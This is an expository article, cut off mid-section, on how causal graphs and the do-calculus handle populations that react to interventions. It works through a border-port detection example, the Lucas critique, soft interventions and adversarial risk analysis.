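# Causal graphs for populations that react intelligently to interventions

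## What does a causal graph assume about the people or things it describes?

A causal graph is a diagram in which points stand for variables and arrows for the direct influence of one variable on another. Combined with a set of probabilities, it becomes a model for predicting the effect of an intervention, such as giving a drug or posting more officers at a border crossing. The analyst changes the part of the model that the intervention affects, leaves the rest as it was, and recalculates the probabilities. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Bayesian networks, the most popular family of these models, in 1986. In 1995 he published the do-calculus, a set of rules for using them to reason about interventions.

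A standard causal graph assumes that everything else works as it did before the intervention. This is often reasonable for a tumour, which cannot find out about a treatment plan, but less safe for a smuggler, who may hear of new checks at one harbour and use another. In problems like the smuggler's, the defender is the party that chooses the intervention, the adversary is the party with a reason to defeat it, and the reaction is whatever the adversary does differently because of what it knows or expects about the intervention. Finding exactly where a standard causal graph rules out a reaction requires looking at how the graph is turned into numbers.

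### Bayesian networks and the do-operator

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a collection of probability tables. The graph is directed and acyclic, which means that every connection is an arrow and no route along the arrows leads back to its start. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Each variable has one table, listing the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, define the network by the requirement that these tables multiply together to give the joint probability of all the variables:

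p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | pa₁) × p(x₂ | pa₂) × … × p(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ. Each term on the right is a factor.

In an invented hospital, doctors record how severe each patient's illness is (S), whether they treat the patient (T) and whether the patient recovers (Y). Severity influences both the decision to treat and the chance of recovery, and treatment influences recovery, so the arrows are S → T, S → Y and T → Y. The joint distribution factors into p(s), p(t | s) and p(y | s, t).

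So far the arrows only show one way to split the joint distribution into conditional ones. Reversing all three would give a network that fits the joint distribution equally well, because the split works with the variables in any order. Hammond and colleagues call this the associational level. It is enough for forecasting a system that nobody disturbs, but predicting the effect of a deliberate change from outside requires arrows that reflect causes.

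Pearl writes such a change as do(x). As Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines it, the operator deletes from the model whatever normally determines X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In terms of factors, the result is the truncated product formula, which Riccomagno and Smith (2007), in *The causal manipulation of chain event graphs*, take as their starting point. If the intervention fixes Xⱼ at the value x̂ⱼ, the distribution of the remaining variables is

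p(all xᵢ with i ≠ j | do(x̂ⱼ)) = the product of p(xᵢ | paᵢ) over every i except j,

with Xⱼ set to x̂ⱼ wherever it appears among the parents. One factor drops out and the others stay.

For example, suppose half the patients are severe cases, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severe cases recover 50% of the time with treatment and 30% without, and mild cases recover 90% of the time with treatment and 70% without, so treatment adds 20 percentage points in both groups. Yet in the hospital's records 58% of treated patients recover against 62% of untreated ones, because the treated patients are mostly severe cases. The truncated product removes the doctors' selection, p(t | s), and keeps the other two factors. The recovery rate is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 under do(treat) and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50 under do(do not treat), which is the same 20-point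 difference as within each group.

The calculation takes p(s) and p(y | s, t) from the idle system, which is the system without any new intervention, and applies them to a hospital that treats everyone. This assumes that the intervention is surgical, meaning that it replaces only the factors it targets and leaves the others unchanged. It also assumes invariance, meaning that a factor stays the same when somebody intervenes elsewhere. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee either property. If the hospital announced its new policy and severely ill people began travelling there from other towns, p(s) would change, and 0.70 would be the wrong answer.

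*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) adds to the graph a regime indicator F, a label with no probability distribution. F takes the value ∅ when the data come from the undisturbed system, and another value for each intervention. Invariance then becomes an explicit statement about F. In the hospital example, someone who knows the hospital has to argue for two such statements: severity does not depend on F, and recovery does not depend on F once severity and treatment are known. The graph represents both by having an arrow from F to treatment (T) and no other arrows from F. Dawid holds that statements like these make up the graph's whole causal content, that the directions of the other arrows add nothing to it, and that even the simplest of these statements will often be hard to justify.

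### What the do-calculus does

In the hospital example every variable is recorded, so the truncated product gives the answer directly. Often some variables are not recorded, and the analyst can use the do-calculus to find out whether the available data are still enough to answer the question. The do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). The aim is to reach an expression without do(·), which the analyst can estimate from observational data.

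The rules depend on d-separation, a way of reading independence from a graph. A path is any sequence of neighbouring variables with no repeats, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) whose middle variable B is in the set. It also blocks a path if two arrows on the path meet at B (A → B ← C) and neither B nor anything downstream of B is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, those variables are independent given the set.

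Let X, Y, Z and W be separate groups of variables in a causal graph.

Rule 1 allows the analyst to add or drop an observation. Once X is fixed and W is known, Z can go if it carries no further information about Y:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

The condition is that X and W together block every path between Y and Z in the graph without the arrows into X.

Rule 2 allows an exchange of an action for an observation. Setting Z and merely seeing Z lead to the same prediction when nothing connects Z to Y except Z's own effects:

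P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

Here X and W must block every path between Y and Z in the graph with the arrows into X and out of Z removed.

Rule 3 allows the analyst to add or drop an action, when the action makes no difference to Y:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

To apply this rule, one first removes the arrows into X, then the arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of anything in W. X and W must block every path between Y and Z in the remaining graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus* also gives a version that some people find easier. It gives each variable a switch that is off when the system is left alone and otherwise forces the variable to take a value. An action on Z is then irrelevant to Y if X and W block every path from Z's switch to Y once the arrows into X are removed. The switch closely resembles Dawid's regime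 indicator.

The hospital calculation uses Rules 2 and 3 once each. Probability theory alone gives P(y | do(t)) as the sum over s of P(y | do(t), s) × P(s | do(t)). With the arrows out of T removed, the only path from T to Y is T ← S → Y, and conditioning on S blocks it, so Rule 2 turns P(y | do(t), s) into P(y | t, s). With the arrows into T removed instead, the only path from T to S is T → Y ← S, which is blocked because both arrows point into Y, so Rule 3 turns P(s | do(t)) into P(s). The result is the sum over s of P(y | t, s) × P(s), which contains no do(·) and matches the figures above.

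When a derivation like this succeeds, the effect is identifiable. Pearl calls a quantity identifiable, given a set of assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the distribution of the data also agree on the quantity. Suppose the hospital had never recorded severity. Its records would show recovery rates of 58% with treatment and 62% without. The model above, in which treatment raises recovery by 20 points, would produce these rates, but so would a model with the same graph in which severity has no effect on recovery and treatment lowers it by 4 points. No number of further records of the same kind could distinguish the two models, so the effect would not be identifiable. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) stresses that the usual notion of identifiability generally assumes infinite data. An identifiable effect may still be impossible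 to estimate accurately from two hundred patients.

Pearl proved the rules of do-calculus sound and conjectured that they were also sufficient. Shpitser and Pearl proved the conjecture in 2006, as did Huang and Valtorta independently, whose proof later went online as *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012). So if repeated use of the rules cannot remove the do(·) from a causal effect, observational data do not determine that effect. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) confirms that the rules are sufficient for the classical problems, but shows that they are not when the analyst starts from an arbitrary collection of distributions. In the paper's counterexample, data on three separate pairs of variables determine the joint distribution of a fourth pair, but no sequence of the rules derives it.

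All of these results assume that the graph is correct. If it leaves out an arrow for a real causal effect, the rules will still give an answer, but that answer can be wrong.

### An agent and three ports

*Bayesian Graphs of Intelligent Causation* (Ramiah, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a defender who learns that an adversary may send an agent to enter the country secretly through one of three ports. The agent comes with probability p_Z, chooses port 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, and is detected at those ports with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The defender is considering much stricter police checks at port 1, which would raise p₁ to 1 and leave p₂ and p₃ unchanged. The defender cares only about whether the police catch the agent, so the value of each option is its probability of detection.

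Ramiah and colleagues leave the probabilities as symbols. For illustration, let the agent be certain to come (p_Z = 1), let the port probabilities be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let the detection probabilities be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. An event tree lays out every way in which the story can unfold:

```
agent sent
  |
  |-- port 1 (0.5) --|-- detected   (0.4)   path: 0.20
  |                  |-- undetected (0.6)   path: 0.30
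  |
  |-- port 2 (0.3) --|-- detected   (0.2)   path: 0.06
  |                  |-- undetected (0.8)   path: 0.24
  |
  |-- port 3 (0.2) --|-- detected   (0.3)   path: 0.06
                     |-- undetected (0.7)   path: 0.14
```

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The three paths that end in detection have probabilities 0.20, 0.06 and 0.06, so the chance of catching the agent in the idle system is 0.32.

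A chain event graph is a compressed version of such a tree. A situation is a point in the tree where something has yet to happen. Two situations are in the same stage if the next step has the same probabilities from both, and in the same position if the whole future has the same probabilities from both. The analyst merges situations that share a position into one point, and merges all the endings into a single final point, the sink. In the port example the three detection probabilities differ, so only the endings merge. If the detection probability were 20% at both ports 2 and 3, their situations would merge into one point with two edges leading into it. If agents who got through port 2 then faced a second checkpoint inland, and those who got through port 3 did not, the two situations would still share a stage but not a position.

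In *stCEG*, a paper presenting software for these graphs, Calley and Williamson (2025) build one from records of homicides in London. Their tree splits first by method of killing and then by the victim's sex. They judge that killings with a blunt implement and killings with a knife have the same probabilities for the victim's sex, and that the later branches also match, so they merge the two situations.

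One could put the ports into a Bayesian network instead, and any discrete Bayesian network has an equivalent chain event graph. The tree has an advantage when some events can happen only if earlier ones turn out a certain way. If the adversary sends nobody, there is no port and no detection, so a Bayesian network needs invented values such as "no port". Calley and Williamson give the example of a hospital that cannot schedule a second operation for a patient who died in the first. Riccomagno and Smith use a burglary suspect whom the police may have to release on a technicality, in which case no laboratory examines the suspect's clothes for glass and no witness testifies. They also consider a conditional intervention, forcing the witness to identify the suspect only if the glass matches. The usual reading of their Bayesian network cannot express this intervention. They concede that a skilled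 modeller could express it by adding an arrow or redefining the variables, but this would lose some of the information in the drawing.

In Riccomagno and Smith's definition of an intervention on a tree, the analyst picks a set of situations and gives each one a new distribution. All other situations keep their old distributions.

### Perfect checks change one row of a table

If the defender puts perfect checks at port 1 and changes nothing else, detection becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, a gain of 0.30.

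This is not quite a do(·) in the sense defined earlier. Written as a Bayesian network, with an arrow from port to detection, the example has two variables that somebody could fix. Fixing the port at 1 would mean marching the agent to port 1, where the chance of detection is the old 0.4. Fixing detection at "yes" would mean catching the agent everywhere. The police are doing neither of these things. They alter one row of the table that gives detection for each port:

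| Port the agent enters | Chance of detection, idle system | Chance of detection, perfect checks at port 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Detection remains uncertain and still depends on the port. Many real interventions are like this, and Correa and Bareinboim argue in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* that practical settings often call for more than setting a variable to a constant. Bynum and colleagues list the usual kinds of intervention. An atomic intervention sets a variable to a constant, a conditional one makes it a fixed function of other observed variables, and a stochastic one gives it a new probability distribution that may depend on those variables. The checks are stochastic in this sense because detection at ports 2 and 3 is still uncertain. On the tree, the same act looks much more like Pearl's original operation, because once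 the agent reaches the point for port 1, the defender forces events along the edge marked "detected".

### A definition that covers both kinds of graph

Bayesian networks and chain event graphs handle interventions in very similar ways, so Ramiah and colleagues set out to define what they have in common. They call this a causal algebra, a rule that turns a model of the idle system and a set of replaced factors into a model of the system after the intervention.

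The definition has three ingredients. There is a graph G, a set of factors that the graph calls for, and a combining formula f that assembles the factors into a joint distribution. For each intervention d that the defender might make, including doing nothing, there is a set of factors P(d). This set divides into the factors that also belong to the idle system, P⁰(d), and the new ones, P¹(d). The algebra is the map

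(idle distribution, P¹(d)) → distribution after d,

which takes the kept factors from the idle model, puts in the new ones, and applies f.

Two conditions make this useful. The graph and the formula must remain valid under every intervention on the defender's list. Ramiah and colleagues say this invariance is what makes an idle model causal. Each intervention should also have a local effect, so that most factors in the formula stay the same as in the idle system. A defender who knows the idle system then needs to find only a few new numbers for each intervention.

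| | Bayesian network | Chain event graph |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Variables joined by arrows | Positions joined by the edges of the merged tree |
| Factors | One conditional distribution for each variable | One distribution for each stage |
| Combining formula | Multiply over all the variables | Multiply along each path from the root to the sink |
| Replaced factors | Those of the variables the defender acts on | Those of the stages where the defender acts |
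| Kept factors | All the others | All the others |

The truncated product formula is the case in the middle column where the replaced factor puts probability 1 on a single value. Softer interventions also fit in that column, but they replace the factor with a less extreme distribution. Cremaschi, Leonelli and Varando (2025) follow the same pattern with trees in *Bayesian Causal Effect Estimation for Categorical Data using Staged Tree Models*. They estimate the effects of medical treatments, including that of electronic fetal monitoring on caesarean delivery, by replacing the treatment distribution with a single certain value and leaving all other factors unchanged. Ramiah and colleagues count several more specialised graphs as instances of their definition, including models of commodity flows and Bayesian networks that run over many time steps.

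The difference between the two columns affects how small a part of the model an intervention can replace. In the Bayesian network of the ports, the whole table for detection is one factor, so the perfect checks replace all of it, even though two of its rows stay the same. In the chain event graph, each row is a separate factor. The idle model has five factors: the chance that the agent comes, the three port probabilities taken together, and a pair of detection probabilities for each port. The checks replace only one of these, changing (0.4, 0.6) to (1, 0).

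With the other four in place, the benefit of the checks has a simple form:

gain in detection = p_Z × q₁ × (1 − p₁)

In the example, the gain is 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. It is larger when the agent is more likely to come and choose port 1, and smaller when the existing checks there are better. It is never negative, so a defender should always accept free checks. By the same formula, perfect checks would add 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 at port 2 and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 at port 3, so port 1 is the best place for a single set.

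### Where the passive population comes in

The calculation keeps four factors, including the agent's choice of port, (q₁, q₂, q₃). In the idle system, the agent goes to port 1 half the time and faces a 40% risk of capture there. After the intervention, checks at port 1 catch every agent who goes there, but the model still uses a probability of one half for that choice. These visits to port 1 contribute 0.50 of the predicted 0.62.

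The analyst assumes that the agent is passive by grouping the port probabilities with those kept unchanged after the intervention. The shape of the tree does not require this assumption. Ramiah and colleagues point out that this tree imposes no restriction on its probabilities, so it stays valid whatever they turn out to be after the intervention. The formula for multiplying along the paths does not depend on the agent's behaviour either.

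Causal graphs conventionally assume that a surgical change to a later factor leaves the probabilities of earlier events unchanged. This is sound for physical causes, since replacing a smoke alarm does not alter the chance that a fire has started. But people can anticipate later events, so what an agent expects to happen at port 1 may influence the choice of port, even though that choice comes before detection. In Dawid's notation, the analyst has drawn an arrow from the regime indicator, which represents the intervention, to detection, but none from the indicator to the choice of port. Most published graphs have no regime indicator, so they do not show that the second arrow has been left out.

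An agent who has not heard about the checks has no reason to choose differently, however intelligent the agent is, so the old port probabilities still apply. Ramiah and colleagues offer the calculation for exactly that case. If a better-informed agent did react, it would be wrong to carry over the probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whether the reaction counted against the do-calculus or only against the graph.

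## Does an intelligent reaction break do-calculus or only the graph?

Ramiah and colleagues blame the standard causal algebras, which typically assume that the population will not react intelligently to frustrate an intervention. They argue that this assumption is rarely appropriate when there is an adversary. They grant that Pearl's way of changing a Bayesian network works in a surprising number of medical and public health problems. But they consider it usually unsuitable for military and criminal problems, because a Bayesian network is often a clumsy description of how a plot unfolds and an adversary's reaction tends to change far more than the one or two factors that the defender replaces.

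The opposing view is that do-calculus does not require a passive population. If the agent reacts, the analyst's graph is missing a path from the intervention, through what the agent knows, to what the agent does.

### The rules are theorems about a given graph

In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013), Pearl presents the three rules as a theorem about a given probability distribution and graph. All three follow from reading do(x) as replacing the mechanism that normally sets X. The theorem does not establish whether the graph is right.

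In the port example, let C be the strictness of the checks at port 1, B the port that the agent chooses, and D detection. In the passive graph, C → D ← B, the only path between C and B is blocked because its two arrows meet at D. Rule 3 therefore gives P(b | do(c)) = P(b), so the old port probabilities still apply after the checks change. Now let K be what the agent knows about the checks, and add the arrows C → K → B. This path is open, so Rule 3 no longer allows the analyst to replace P(b | do(c)) with P(b). The rules are the same for both graphs, but they allow the mistaken replacement only in the passive one. The completeness proofs don't prevent this mistake, because they also take the graph as given.

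Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, describes a graph as a qualitative abstraction of a set of functions, and it shows only which inputs each function has. The statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth thought it unlikely that a "virtual intervention on a probability distribution" would accurately represent a real one. In a 2015 post on the same blog, Pearl replied that the calculus operates on a model of how the data arise, and predicts effects from causal assumptions already in the graph. Sceptics could test this by simulating a system on a computer and comparing the results with the predictions. The simulation could include an adversary, but the calculus would predict the results correctly only if its graph included the adversary's source of information.

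Similar failures occur without any adversary. One reader of Pearl's blog described a randomised trial of vitamin E injections for babies in incubators who were at risk of an eye disease. The injections seemed to work, but the benefit turned out to come from opening the pressurised, oxygen-rich incubators several times a day for the injections, which lowered the oxygen in the babies' blood. The trial had changed both vitamin E and oxygen, and a graph with a single arrow from vitamin E to eyesight would have missed the effect of oxygen. News of a police operation is a similar side effect.

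Pearl's defence is logically sound, because a wrong graph cannot refute a theorem that takes the graph as given. But the defence shifts all the risk to the graph, and the analyst cannot tell from the calculation that an arrow is missing. In the port example, the prediction of 0.62 was correctly derived from a graph that an informed agent would have made false.

Ramiah and colleagues concede the logical point in their remedy. They treat the idle system as a margin of a larger model, meaning what remains after summing over variables that the idle system does not reveal. They add that this idea is already central to Pearl's account of identification in Bayesian networks. They object to keeping the small graph because its rules for intervention would look mysterious. Checks at port 1 would change the probability of an earlier event, the choice of port, for reasons that appear nowhere in the graph.

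### Economists met the problem first

Trygve Haavelmo discussed a version of this problem in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He called a relation autonomous to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure exactly how a car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. That relation is good enough for driving that car on that road, but it may fail if any working part of the car changes. The laws that govern the engine's parts are more autonomous. In causal-graph terms, an autonomous relation is a highly invariant factor.

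The economists James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto later discussed the do-calculus as a formal version of Haavelmo's approach to policy. They preferred their own operator, "fix", and reported that it avoids limitations of the do operator. Pearl regards the two operators as equivalent.

Autonomous relations can be hard to find, and Jacob Marschak asked in 1953 when a policymaker needs them. One of his examples was a tax on a monopolist. If the tax has varied in the past, a curve fitted to old tax rates and outputs may be enough to predict the effect of another change. If it has never varied, the records don't show its effect, and the government needs to know the demand and costs behind the monopolist's decision. Similarly, a defender who has openly tightened and relaxed the checks at port 1 many times may be able to learn from the records how the agents react, but a defender about to do so for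 the first time cannot.

People choose their behaviour partly in response to policy, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another designed to exploit it. Robert Lucas gave this argument its best-known form in "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976). *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) notes that Lucas acknowledged the main point was not entirely original.

The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unemployment rate u depends on how far inflation π exceeds the inflation that people expect, πᵉ:

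u = 5 − 0.5 × (π − πᵉ)

As long as people expect 2% inflation, the data will fit u = 6 − 0.5π. A government that treated this line as a stable law would expect 6% inflation to reduce unemployment to 3%. Once people came to expect 6%, unemployment would return to 5%. In this example the first equation is autonomous, but the fitted line is not, because it has the old expectations built into it.

Economists also like to cite the security at Fort Knox, according to the Mercatus Center's *The Legacy of Trailblazing Economist Robert Lucas*. The base stores much of the United States' gold under heavy guard. Nobody has ever robbed it, so a naive analyst might conclude from the records that the government could save money by dismissing the guards. The number of robberies is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Treated as a surgical intervention, dismissing the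 guards raises that chance to nearly 1. The analyst mistakenly keeps the old number of attempts, which is zero, and so predicts no robberies. The port calculation contains the same error in a milder form.

Lucas's remedy was to model the preferences, technology and resources behind people's decisions, and use them to derive how people would behave under the new policy. This is close to what Pearl's defenders recommend, because it enlarges the model until the remaining parts are autonomous. It still assumes that preferences stay the same under the new policy, and they may not. Lucas was also writing mostly about firms and households, which have no particular wish to see a policy fail and little reason to hide their plans.

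### Writing the reaction in by hand

Dawid adds regime indicators to a graph to mark which factors a policy may change. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) notes that there is no prior reason to expect variables to have the same joint distribution under different interventions, so in general each regime needs its own graph. A single graph can represent all the regimes only if the factors without an indicator stay the same across them. The paper also lets each indicator point only into the variable it intervenes on, so a single indicator for the checks cannot represent the agent's reaction. To include the reaction, the analyst has to add an indicator for the agent's choice or make the checks a variable with effects of their own.

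Suppose the analyst adds the second indicator, so that one represents the police checks and the other represents how the agent chooses a port. Dawid explains that indicators need not be random, and that independence between two of them can mean that the value of one does not restrict the value of the other. If these two are independent in that sense, the model allows strict checks with either the agent's old habits or new ones. A reaction links the two indicators, since strict checks that the agent knows about would then go with new habits. The notation can represent this link, but the analyst has to specify it.

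Sigma-calculus, the calculus for soft interventions, goes further in the same direction. Bill Shipley of the Université de Sherbrooke complained on Pearl's blog in 2000 that do(x) removes the existing causes of X, whereas adding fertiliser to a field leaves the existing causes of its fertility in place. A soft intervention can keep the existing causes. The perfect checks at port 1 do so, since detection still depends on the port. In the notation of *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012), a strategy σ changes the factor P(v | pa) to P(v | pa; σ).

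Correa and Bareinboim's sigma-calculus has three rules that parallel Pearl's, but they compare one regime with another. One rule allows an observation to be dropped if it adds no information under a given regime. Another allows a change of regime for X when the value of X is known, if X's effects are the only connection between X and the outcome under both regimes. The third allows the change even when X's value is unknown, if X makes no difference to the outcome. Bynum and colleagues describe the rules as complete for soft interventions.

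None of this depends on who changes the mechanism. In the port example, the police change the factor for detection and the agent changes the factor for the choice of port, so the analyst can treat the reaction as a second soft intervention:

P(detected; σ_police, σ_agent) = the sum over ports b of P(detected | b; σ_police) × P(b; σ_agent)

With perfect checks at port 1, and the detection probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 at the other two, the result depends heavily on the agent's new habits. These are some invented possibilities:

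| Agent's probabilities for ports 1, 2 and 3 | Chance of detection | Change from the idle system (0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (no reaction) | 0.62 | +0.30 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.39 | +0.07 |
| 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.20 | −0.12 |

In the last two rows, perfect checks at port 1 make the agent harder to catch. The formula is valid in every row, and neither it nor the idle probabilities show which row is right. An agent who cared only about evading detection would already prefer port 2, where the risk is 20%, to port 1, where it is 40%. This agent picks port 1 half the time, so the agent must have some other reason or be misinformed, and the right row depends on which.

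Pearl's work on clinical trials runs into the same gap. As word spreads that a treatment works, Pearl observes, the people who seek it may come to differ from those who took part in the trial. If the differences come down to a suitable set of characteristics Z, recorded before treatment, the analyst can reweight the trial's results:

P\*(y | do(x)) = the sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The star marks the later population, and P\*(z) is the mix of characteristics in that population, which has to come from data on it. A defender who is still planning the checks cannot collect that data, because the later population does not exist yet.

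### How far adding nodes can go

An ordinary causal model can represent one adversary with a known response. Suppose the agent goes to port 1 unless it hears that checks are strict, in which case it goes to port 2. The choice of port is then a function of what the agent knows, and the graph with C → K → B represents it fully. The defender needs only this function, however cunning the agent is. If news of strict checks reaches the agent 70% of the time, the chance of detection is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, compared with 0.40 in an idle system in which this agent always uses port 1.

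Ordinary nodes work less well when the agent responds to a probability. Suppose inspectors turn up at a harbour on 10% of days, chosen at random, and the police raise this to 50%. On a day without inspectors, the quay looks the same under either policy, but a smuggler who knows the policy will behave differently. The smuggler is responding to the distribution of a variable whose value is not yet settled, but an arrow in an ordinary causal graph carries only values. An analyst who foresees this particular change can add a variable for the inspection rate. To cover responses to any policy change, the model needs such a node for every distribution that agents might care about. Mechanism nodes in causal games serve this purpose.

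An agent's policy is also awkward to treat as an ordinary variable. Smithline (2025) points out in *Causality and Game Theory* that agents choose their policies strategically and may have more than one rational choice. Suppose that the risk of detection is 20% at both port 2 and port 3, that port 1 is closed, and that the agent cares only about getting through. Every way of dividing its visits between the two ports is then equally good for the agent, but the division can matter to the defender. If an undetected entry does one unit of damage through port 2 and three units through port 3, the expected damage per visit ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, depending on the division.

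An ordinary causal model gives one distribution for each intervention. Here the answer is a set of distributions, one for each rational policy. Smithline argues that a game does not determine a unique forecast unless the analyst adds a rule for selecting among them. The analyst can add such a rule or assign a probability to each distribution, but the forecast then depends on that choice as well as on the graph.

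Policies may also depend on one another. Say the police have one patrol for two harbours and catch the smuggler only if both choose the same harbour. If the smuggler favours the first harbour, the patrol should always go there, but if the patrol always goes there, the smuggler should use the second. Any rule the police write down for the smuggler describes the smuggler's response to a particular police policy, so it may stop being true once the police act on it. The only stable outcome is for each side to choose each harbour half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which each policy is a best response to the other. Arrows in both directions between the two policies would form a loop, so the graph would have to be cyclic. Smithline adds that when one player in a game changes strategy, it is rarely right to hold everything else fixed, because the others may have good reason to adjust.

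### A scripted attacker and peers who move at the same time

Whether an ordinary causal model is enough therefore depends on the opponent. CAGE-2 is a benchmark for automated cyber-defence, in which a program defends a simulated computer network. Its attackers follow fixed scripts. They may have to repeat a step when the defender repairs a machine, but they don't adapt their strategy to the defender's, so ordinary causal methods suit the benchmark well. Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), combines a causal model of CAGE-2 with a search through the defender's possible actions. Success on this benchmark is evidence of a good defence against those scripts, but much weaker evidence of a good defence against an attacker who studies the defender. For attackers who adapt, Hammar uses game theory in another chapter and computes strategies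 by fictitious play, a procedure in which each side repeatedly finds a best response to the other's past behaviour.

Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, rule out an immediate reaction by an axiom. They train neural networks to predict what happens next in simulated tasks with several agents, such as getting past one another in a narrow corridor. Their aim is to separate the physics of the environment, which stays the same whoever is acting, from the agents' strategies. For an intervention on agent i, with H standing for the history so far, their central result is

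P(next state | do(action of i), H) = the sum over the others' actions of P(next state | all actions, H) × P(others' actions | H)

The last factor is the same as it would be without the intervention. The proof relies on an axiom that the agents act simultaneously and do not directly influence one another's actions. This is reasonable within a single step, since no agent can respond to a move that has not yet happened. The others can respond at the next step, when the move is part of the history.

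The axiom does not determine what happens when the others learn that agent i has adopted a new policy. Suppose that, after a given history, the other robot in the corridor gives way 70% of the time, and that the two jam whenever both press on. A robot that presses on will cause a jam 30% of the time. If the other robot learns that this one now always presses on, it may start giving way every time, which would reduce the jam rate to zero. The equation can produce either number, but Ghosh and colleagues state that the user has to specify the others' policy when making a prediction.

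Their experiments test the part of the model they expect to be stable. Replacing some of the agents' actions with random ones during data collection reduced prediction error under adversarial policies by up to about 100-fold. This is good evidence that the networks had learned physics that still holds when agents behave in unfamiliar ways. But the experimenters supplied the adversarial policies, so the networks never had to predict which policy an adversary would adopt.

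## How is an adversary's reaction written into a causal graph?

Ramiah and colleagues keep the causal algebra, with the same rule for combining factors, and add the adversary's reaction to the graph as another factor. They start from the graph of the idle system and add whatever would determine the adversary's response to each intervention on the defender's list. They then simplify the graph by asking what a rational adversary would do, before looking for numerical values.

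The reasoning about the adversary comes from adversarial risk analysis (ARA), a Bayesian method in which one party models the other's reasoning, puts probabilities on the other's choice and then maximises its own expected utility. The analyst works for the defender, so every probability in the model is the defender's, including those about what the adversary believes.

### Knowledge, aims and capabilities

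The defender has to add three things to the idle graph: the adversary's knowledge, aims and capabilities. Knowledge, K, is whether and when the adversary discovers the intervention. Aims are written as a utility function, U\*. Capabilities, C, are the resources, skills and habitual methods that limit how the adversary can react. Ramiah and colleagues assume that aims and capabilities are the same whatever the defender does, so an intervention can change the adversary's behaviour only through what the adversary knows.

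Once these three are settled, the adversary picks the reaction that it expects to serve it best:

r\*(d) = the feasible reaction to intervention d with the highest expected U\*, given K and C

The adversary calculates this expectation using its own probabilities. A defender who knew those probabilities, as well as U\*, K and C, could predict the reaction with certainty, and the graph would not need a separate node for it. In practice the defender is unsure of them, so it predicts the reaction for each possible combination and averages the predictions.

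In the port example, the agent may hear about the strict checks, but only after arriving outside a port. An agent who hears about them outside port 1 can go to port 2 or port 3, or give up, depending partly on whether the other ports are within reach.

The graph depends on when the adversary hears about the intervention. Ramiah and colleagues draw the node for knowledge before the choice of port, which creates two points where the agent ends up outside a port, one for agents who will hear and one for agents who won't. They put both points in the same stage, with the same idle probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because the news comes too late to affect where the agent goes first. If the adversary could hear before sending anyone, the two points would need separate probabilities.

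### What a rational adversary lets the defender leave out

A graph enlarged in this way often contains more than the defender needs. Suppose the adversary wants only to get an agent in undetected. Any attempt then has some chance of success and staying at home has none, so the defender can treat an agent's arrival as certain and delete the branch where none comes. An agent outside port 2 or port 3 has no reason to react to the news, because the checks at port 1 don't affect the risk there. An agent outside port 1 who hears the news and believes it will leave, since staying means certain capture, and will try another port if one is within reach.

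None of these steps requires an exact number. They would be the same if the detection probability at port 2 were 5% or 60%.

A longer game can sometimes be simplified a great deal. In *A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games*, Thwaites and Smith (2017) model a contest between the provider of a website that radicalises vulnerable people and a government department trying to stop it. Each side moves twice, and chance governs the behaviour of one vulnerable visitor and of a radical group connected to the site. They analyse the game for the provider, who believes that nothing after the group cuts contact affects either side's payoff, so those branches can be removed. The remaining graph has 32 points at which the department decides whether to arrest the visitor. From there, the payoffs depend only on the provider's latest post, the department's decision and the visitor's response, so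 the 32 points merge into two. The visitor's first action on the site and whether the visitor noticed being watched both drop out of the graph.

### The port example with a reaction

The formulas in Ramiah and colleagues' paper contain several errors. They have misplaced brackets and a missing term, compound the daily chance of discovery incorrectly, and compare two ports by the odds of detection, although the agent would compare them by the odds of evading it. The formulas below are rederived from the paper's graph.

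The defender keeps the idle probabilities for the first port and for detection at ports 2 and 3. The probability of detection at port 1 rises to 1. The defender then adds the probability k that the agent hears about the checks, and the probabilities of where an informed agent outside port 1 will go.

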